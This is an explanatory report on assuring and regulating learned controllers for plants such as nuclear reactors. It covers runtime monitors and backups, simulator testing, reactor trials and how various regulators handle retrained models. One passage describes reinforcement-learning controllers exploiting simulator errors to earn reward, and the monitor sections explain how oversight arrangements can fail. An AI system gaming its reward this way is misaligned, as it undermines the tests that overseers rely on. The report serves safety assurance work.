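The last three terms allow for sensor error, the rise before the backup takes over, and the rise while the valve closes. The backup closes the valve if the predicted peak exceeds 5 metres. The network therefore keeps control only up to a reading of 4.35 metres when the valve is wide open, and up to about 4.87 metres when it is a fifth open.

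This calculation does not depend on how the network computes its commands. Even if the network opened the valve as fast as possible at the worst moment, the water would stay within the limit. The safety claim depends on the monitor's calculation, the backup's ability to close the valve, and the time they take. Suppose wear doubles the closing time to 40 seconds and nobody updates the monitor. If the switch happens at a reading of 4.35 metres with the valve wide open, the water could reach 5.5 metres.

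The arrangement can also fail completely if the monitor shares the network's sensor. Suppose the sensor sticks at 3 metres. The network holds the valve open because the reading is low. The monitor calculates a peak of 3.65 metres and leaves the network in control, while the real level climbs from 3 to 5 metres in 40 seconds. A separate float switch at 4.4 metres, connected directly to the backup, would prevent this.

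Engineers also have to identify every limit that matters. If emergency pumps draw from the tank, too little water is also dangerous, and a backup that only closes the inlet valve could let the tank run dry. The backup would then have to keep the level between an upper and a lower limit, which makes it more complex and harder to justify as the "possibly perfect" channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument.

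Some trials use a simpler safeguard that limits each command. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes experiments on a fusion device in the United States. A controller trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning chose the actuator commands entirely by itself, within hard-coded limits that protected the machine. It met the requirement to produce new commands every 50 milliseconds. Limits like these prevent extreme commands, but a series of permitted commands can still lead to an unsafe state. For example, limiting the tank's valve to 80 per cent open would only delay the rise from 3 to 5 metres by ten seconds.

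### How far can simulated tests be trusted?

A simulator can supply the thousands of demands that the demand-count formula requires, but the result also depends on how well it represents the plant. Suppose it misrepresents a share m of real demands. In the worst case, the network fails on all of them, so

PFD ≤ p + m

where p is the limit that the tests support for the other demands. If the simulator misrepresents one real demand in 1,000, the limits at 95 per cent confidence are as follows:

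| Simulated demands without failure | Limit if the simulator is accurate | Limit if m is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.001 in 1,000 |

After 30,000 tests, engineers would gain much more by checking the simulator against the plant than by running three million tests. But to show from real events alone that m is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 randomly chosen plant transients that the simulator reproduces correctly. Few plants have nearly that many, so the shortage of real demands also limits how well engineers can check the simulator.

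The worst case is pessimistic, because a network may handle a demand correctly even if the simulator got it slightly wrong. Engineers also have reasons to trust a simulator. It calculates flows and temperatures from well-established physics, and they can compare its parts with laboratory experiments. These are good reasons, but they don't give a value for m, so the engineers still have to make a judgement.

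Reinforcement learning is an extra reason for caution about evidence from a simulator. Training favours any action that earns a high reward in the simulator, including actions that work only because of a simulator error. The trained network may therefore steer towards the conditions where the simulator is wrong.

Measurements taken as the plant runs can help correct the simulator. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a model of a fluoride-salt-cooled reactor, and uses a statistical filter to adjust the model as new data arrive. This should reduce m in conditions in which the plant has already run, but it will help less with rare accidents, for which there are few measurements. Every adjustment also changes the simulator, so engineers have to check whether earlier test results still hold.

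### Running alongside the existing controller

A plant can also let the network read live signals and calculate commands while the conventional controller keeps control of the valve. This exposes the network to real sensor noise and operating conditions at little risk. Engineers can investigate every large difference between the two controllers' commands.

But the network's commands do not affect the tank during a parallel trial. As *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) argues, the correctness of reactor control depends on the physical consequences of actions over time. Suppose the tank's network always commands the valve to open 1 percentage point too far. In a parallel trial, this looks like a small, constant disagreement. If the network controlled the valve, the same error would raise the level by 1.8 metres in an hour unless the network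 reacted to the rising water, and the trial cannot test whether it would.

Parallel trials are better evidence for a system that only diagnoses faults than for a controller, because diagnostic output does not change the readings that follow. Even then, nearly all the recordings will show normal operation, so a trial on standby equipment will include few real demands.

After a parallel trial and before full control, engineers can give the network limited control, for example by letting it adjust the valve by up to 2 percentage points either side of the conventional controller's command. They then learn how the plant responds to small corrections from the network, but not to larger ones.

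### Trials on reactors and plant simulators

Researchers have tried learned control for nuclear plants since at least the 1990s. According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, several recent studies report that controllers trained by reinforcement learning followed changes in operating conditions better than conventional controllers with fixed settings. But a controller can have a small average error and still fail badly in a rare transient.

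*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes an adviser for reactor operators, from work led by North Carolina State University. Trained models diagnose the state of the plant, predict the effects of possible actions and rank those actions for the operator. The researchers rated two sources of uncertainty as having a high impact on the predictions: errors passed on from the diagnosis, and how well the training data covered the range of control actions. Either could make an unsafe recommendation look safe. For instance, if the system underestimates a loss of coolant flow, all its later predictions start from the wrong state.

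*An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a controller that uses a model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the best one. Agarwal's team at Idaho National Laboratory has tested it on a simulated microreactor, including cases where some of the heat pipes that cool the core fail. By March 2026, the team had also moved an actuator remotely at PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, and set up two-way communication with the reactor.

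The team's eight proposed tests at PUR-1 are more demanding. They include a drifting sensor, false data from a cyberattack, a loss of communication, and an unexpected change in reactivity, which pushes the reactor's power up or down. The tests would show how the controller behaves when something goes wrong, which matters more for a "sufficiently low" finding than how smoothly it holds power steady.

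In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a system with a reinforcement learning model had adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor in Indiana, in real time. PUR-1 was a natural choice because it was the first American reactor the NRC licensed with fully digital instrumentation and control, as *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) explains. Computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand. The reactor's safety systems could override the learned controller throughout.

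This trial is an advance on simulation, and its division of authority follows the principle of runtime assurance. But the announcement does not report the power errors, the number of runs or how often the safety systems intervened. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) does not report them either. The controller also corrected only small power fluctuations, in a low-power reactor. The trial therefore shows that the arrangement can work, but an engineer could not use it to estimate a probability of failure.

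Idaho National Laboratory also plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID system combines physical models with machine learning to identify faulty components and explain its findings to operators. The laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* (2026) reports a successful test at its Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. To rely on such a system, engineers would need to know how many faults it misses and how often it raises a false alarm. If it checked a pump every hour and gave a false alarm on one check in 1,000, it would produce about nine false alarms a year for that pump alone, and operators might start to ignore the system.

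### What engineers must redo after retraining

Retraining affects these kinds of evidence differently:

| Evidence | What engineers can keep | What they must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the network | The list of properties | Every proof |
| Proofs about the network and plant together | The plant equations | Every proof |
| Monitor and backup | Their design and test records, if the equipment and limits are unchanged | The estimate of how often the network needs the backup |
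| Simulated tests | Checks of the simulator in conditions the new version will meet | All the tests, with newly drawn demands |
| Parallel trial | Recorded plant signals | The comparison of commands |
| Trial with the network in control | Knowledge of the plant and its demands | The trial itself |

Proofs are often the quickest evidence to redo when a controller changes. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, so attempting them all takes at most six hours. In 2017, *Reluplex* took more than four days to check one property on 41 of the networks. A tool that solved a problem for the old version of a controller may still run out of time on the new one.

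Engineers could also verify the change directly by encoding the old and new networks side by side and trying to prove that their valve commands never differ by more than 1 percentage point. *Reluplex* encoded two copies of the same network in this way to check how much small input changes anywhere in the network's range could affect its output, although this worked only for small networks.

A new version of a learned controller may hand over to its backup more often than the old version did. Suppose the backup fails in one handover out of 10,000. If the old version handed over once a year, the backup would fail about once in 10,000 years. If the new version hands over once a day, the backup would fail about once in 27 years, even though nobody has changed it. Engineers should therefore count the handovers in simulated runs before they install the new version.

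Recordings from a parallel trial are easy to reuse, because the network had no influence on the plant. Engineers can feed a year of signals to the new version in a few hours and compare its commands with the old version's. Recordings made while the old network was in control are less useful, because the new version's commands would have led the plant into different conditions.

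## How do regulators treat changes to learned safety functions?

If engineers retrain the feedwater network on a year of new plant data and replace the evidence that retraining invalidated, someone must then approve the new version before it enters service. Depending on the industry and country, the approver may be the plant's own staff, the company that developed the model, an independent inspection body or a government regulator.

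| Regime | Who decides on a retrained model | What triggers outside approval | Does the regime require a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | The licensee, unless 50.59 sends the change to the NRC | A yes to any of the eight questions | No, a "sufficiently low" judgement can be enough |
| British nuclear plants | The licensee, with the regulator's agreement for the most significant changes | The safety significance of the change | Often, as a claim in the plant's safety case |
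| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or the maker under a plan the FDA has authorised | A significant change outside the plan | No common rate, but each device has performance targets |
| EU AI Act | The provider, or an independent body for some products | A "substantial modification" | No |
| EU machinery | The manufacturer, or an independent body for self-evolving safety functions | A "substantial modification" to such a function | Not in the regulation itself |
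| European civil aircraft | The aviation regulator, or an approved design organisation for minor changes | An appreciable effect on airworthiness | Yes for the aircraft function, but not for its software |

### American nuclear plants

The main guidance on 50.59 does not address learned components. NEI and EPRI's handbook dates from 2002, and neither the NRC's 2018 supplement nor NEI's Appendix D explains how to judge a component whose behaviour comes from data. The rule still applies to such components. Muhlheim and colleagues point out that AI has to run on a digital platform, so it must meet the existing requirements for instrumentation and control systems.

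In principle, a licensee could retrain the feedwater network every year without asking the NRC if it could justify a "sufficiently low" finding each time. But the guidance assumes engineers can work out which functions a change affects. A cautious licensee would probably apply for a licence amendment, though a more confident one might rely on its own judgement.

The NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute to look for gaps of this kind. The institute's report, published in October 2024, examined the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting them. The NRC summarises the result as a framework that is "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where more guidance might help. (Since an executive order of September 2026, the agency's web pages have written "super intelligence" for AI, even for programs that sort event reports.)

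According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category covers periodic testing and monitoring, where the guides are written as if people do this work. The institute considered the guides on safety software adequate for AI, but thought they might need additions. It found that the regulations on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness are a firmer obstacle, because they call for physics-based models.

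"Generally sufficient" is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a guide can be flexible enough to allow a retrained network without helping anyone decide whether the network is safe. None of the eight categories is specifically about retraining, although the institute recommended designs that detect unfamiliar inputs and stop wrong outputs from spreading.

An NRC working group then considered what to write. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists the six recommendations it took from the institute. Four were for guidance on these subjects:

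- the quality of training data
- systematic testing that covers rare events
- fail-safe design and the detection of failures in safety systems
- the testing and documentation of computations and predictions.

The other two were to study the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme.

The group preferred new guidance, which might range from a desk guide for NRC staff to one regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It was less keen on writing new regulations, revising the existing guides one by one, relying on industry standards or making no changes. It recommended choosing the kind of guidance separately for each subject area, starting with specific uses such as online monitoring.

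Starting with specific uses is sensible because the NRC will learn more from real applications than from imagined ones. However, the NRC may not get to learned safety controllers until late, since the industry's early uses of AI are mostly unrelated to safety. Dennis does not mention 50.59, but he acknowledges that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether a case is complete. A licensee that uses 50.59 has the same difficulty and has no NRC reviewer to consult before it installs the change.

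### Principles shared by three nuclear regulators

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC set out common principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, according to its disclaimer, and approval by one of the three regulators does not bind the others.

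The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. The feedwater network belongs in the most demanding group because the valve moves before anyone can check the command. In this group, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the harm when it fails.

The CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that a retrained version may overfit (learn accidental details of its training data) or pick up new biases. They also warn that AI used at several reactor sites could fail at all of them from a common cause. If a supplier retrains one feedwater network for ten plants, a mistake in the new data reaches all ten. Each plant might make its own 50.59 evaluation, but all ten evaluations could rely on the same supplier's tests.

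Changes to a model with no safety function can also affect safety systems. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor protection system has to act more often. A retrained version could cause more trips even if the earlier version gave good advice.

The regulators also write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Taken literally, this is too strong, because engineers can test a frozen network on randomly drawn demands and calculate an upper limit on its failure probability, as they can for other software. The claim is more convincing for failures in a real plant, where engineers don't know exactly which demands will arise. On either reading, the regulators' practical advice holds that developers should rely on the surrounding system for safety, for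 example by letting conventional equipment limit the AI's output.

### Two British views on how much to revalidate

British nuclear licensees sort modifications by safety significance, and ONR can require its agreement before the most significant ones go ahead. The licensee has to show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means making any improvement whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

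ONR commissioned Adelard to study how this could work for AI. Adelard concluded that nobody can yet show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional technology is expected to be. The licensee therefore has to show that the wider system either tolerates the AI's failures or detects them and recovers in time. It must also show that the benefits of using AI outweigh the remaining risk.

Adelard expects complete revalidation after retraining, since even a change in the order of the training examples can significantly alter the result. Changes elsewhere in the plant can also make the old training and test data unsuitable. Adelard suggests that AI may be practical only in systems where the operator expects very few changes, which would rule out many plans for annual retraining.

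A month after Adelard finished its report, ONR took a more relaxed view in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before any formal application. ONR concluded that "not every change requires complete revalidation" and recommended a proportionate method for assessing the impact of each change. It did not present this as a formal regulatory position.

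The two views are closer than they seem, partly because ONR was considering maintenance and upgrades as well as retraining. The sandbox also dealt with models that categorise images, such as radiographs that may show defects in metal. A person can check these models' results, and other steps in the work may catch a mistake. For a network that moves a valve by itself, Adelard's advice is safer, because retraining can change the response to any input. An impact assessment could still spare engineers tasks such as retesting an unchanged monitor, but the retrained network should undergo a full set of new tests.

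### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

The FDA normally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, later changes generally require another submission. This is awkward for makers who hope to improve their software with new data.

In practice, makers usually lock a model once it is on the market, but it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after its release, notes that this gradual decline is not a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database does not capture it. *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 devices with machine learning that the FDA had cleared or authorised by June 2026.

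To make updates easier, the FDA introduced the predetermined change control plan. The Federal Register (2024) announced the first final guidance in December 2024, and the agency issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the maker to describe three things:

1. the modifications it plans to make
2. the methods it will use to develop, validate and install them
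3. the likely effects of the modifications.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then install any change the plan covers without a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also sets out when a modification still needs a new submission.

Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers retrained the model under a plan the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The developers used a locked test set and made sure no patient appeared in both the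 training and test data. They also checked that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one (non-inferiority) for particular groups of patients.

The fixed targets matter because comparison with the previous version alone would allow a slow decline. Suppose a device detects 92 per cent of sick patients, and each update is allowed to lower that rate by up to 2 percentage points. After five updates, the device could detect only 82 per cent, although every version passed. A fixed minimum of 90 per cent would stop the decline after the first update. Small groups need their own minimums, because a 10-point fall in the detection rate for a group that makes up 5 per cent of sick patients lowers the overall rate by only half a point.

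Few devices have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024. Only 28 of them (16.7 per cent) had a plan, and the radiology panel reviewed more than half of those. The FDA did not publish its final guidance until that December, so the count is a poor measure of the guidance's effect. But in May 2026, Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reported new research in which most makers were still not using plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". Some makers, however, may not intend to retrain their devices, or may find it hard to specify future changes before they know what will go wrong.

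### Planned changes under European product law

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. Before selling such a system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it during the original assessment.

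Under the Act, a change is substantial if it was unplanned and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the provider of the feedwater network planned the annual retraining and documented its limits, the new version would not need another assessment. Without such a plan, the provider would have to check whether retraining affected compliance with requirements such as accuracy and robustness. For a neural network, this means testing the new version before deciding whether it needs another assessment.

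The exception for planned changes could become a loophole because, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes, the law does not specify how much detail a provider must give about them. A plan to "retrain annually on new plant data" would cover almost any future version, so a useful plan would need to limit the data, the network design and the permitted change in performance. Even when a change requires a new assessment, providers of safety components for critical infrastructure can carry out the assessment themselves, whereas many medical devices must be assessed by an independent organisation known as a notified body.

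These duties are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to the National Law Review, the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from January 2027. It covers, for example, a learned system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close. If a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, a notified body must assess it before sale. This requirement plainly covers a system that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that the maker froze before sale and retrains once a year.

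The regulation also has its own definition of a substantial modification. The change must be unplanned, must create a new hazard or increase a risk, and must call for further protection, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. Anyone who makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. This definition suits physical changes, such as a new cutting blade, better than changes to network parameters. A factory owner who retrains the robot's network might make it slightly less reliable without meeting the definition, because no new guard is needed.

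### Aviation's unfinished rules

European aviation rules limit how often aircraft functions may fail, but regulators judge the software for those functions mainly by how carefully its developers worked. This method depends on tracing requirements to code, which does not work for a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore been developing "learning assurance", which extends the required evidence to the data and training process.

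In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not fully autonomous AI. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aircraft and air-traffic products that use machine learning. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and the draft focused on models that stop learning before they enter service.

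A consultation proposal and a draft standard do not give a manufacturer a settled way to get a retrained flight-control network approved. Under the ordinary rules for design changes, EASA would probably treat the retraining as a major change, because the manufacturer could not easily show that it had no appreciable effect on the aircraft. EASA and the manufacturer would then have to agree on what evidence is needed in that case.

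### Approve each version, or approve the limits in advance?

Regulators can examine every retrained version before it enters service. This suits neural networks because the effects of retraining are hard to predict. A reviewer would also see what had changed, and might notice if the developer had gradually given the network more to do. Key certification engineers missed a similar expansion of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

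But review takes time, and the version left running may have a known fault. Suppose the feedwater network now fails on one demand in 1,000. A retrained version should fail on one in 10,000, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the retraining went wrong and it fails on one in 100. With one demand a month, waiting a year for approval adds about 0.011 expected failures. Installing the new version immediately adds about 0.006 for every year that a bad version would go undetected. If the review would certainly catch a bad version, waiting reduces expected failures only if it would otherwise take almost two years or longer to detect one.

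Slow approval can also discourage developers from making improvements at all, which helps explain why so many medical models stay locked. And a regulator that has to examine hundreds of versions may give each one little attention.

When a regulator approves a plan for changes in advance, it examines the limits and tests once, and the developer applies them to each new version. For the feedwater network, a plan might allow new data only from normal operation and fix the network's size and inputs. It might also require a proof that the valve never opens more than 80 per cent, a test on 30,000 newly drawn simulated demands with no failures, and a way to restore the old version. A version that missed any requirement would go back to the regulator. Developers have to commit to these requirements before they see the results, so they cannot relax a test that an otherwise attractive version fails.

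50.59 already works partly like a predetermined plan, because it lets licensees make changes that stay within its criteria. A predetermined plan is much more specific, because it also sets the tests in advance. The CNSC, ONR and NRC mention a "pre-determined change control and notification process" in passing, so the idea is not new to nuclear regulators.

A plan's weakness is that the people writing it have to foresee what could go wrong. If the plan's simulator misrepresents a transient, every future version can pass with the same hidden fault. Medical developers can often check a model's answers against later diagnoses, but a nuclear plant has few real emergencies to check its simulator against. A nuclear plan should therefore expire after a set period or whenever the plant's operation changes.

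Repeated use of one test set is a danger under either approach. In a test of 2,995 demands, a version that fails on exactly one demand in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure. If a developer tries 20 such versions, each on newly drawn demands, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The developer could then submit only the version that passed, and the result would look sound to the regulator. A plan should therefore require developers to report every attempt.

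The statistical correction requires only about twice the original number of demands. To keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5 per cent across 20 attempts, each attempt must have at most a 0.25 per cent chance, which takes 5,989 demands without failure. An independent tester could reuse the same 5,989 demands for all 20 attempts if they reported only "pass" or "fail" and stopped at the first pass.

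The calculation no longer holds if developers learn which demands a version failed, because they can train the next version on those demands. But they need this information to correct faults, so the tester should release the failed demands and draw a new test set for the next version. Drawing a new set is easy with a simulator, but a hospital may need years to collect enough new cases of a rare disease.
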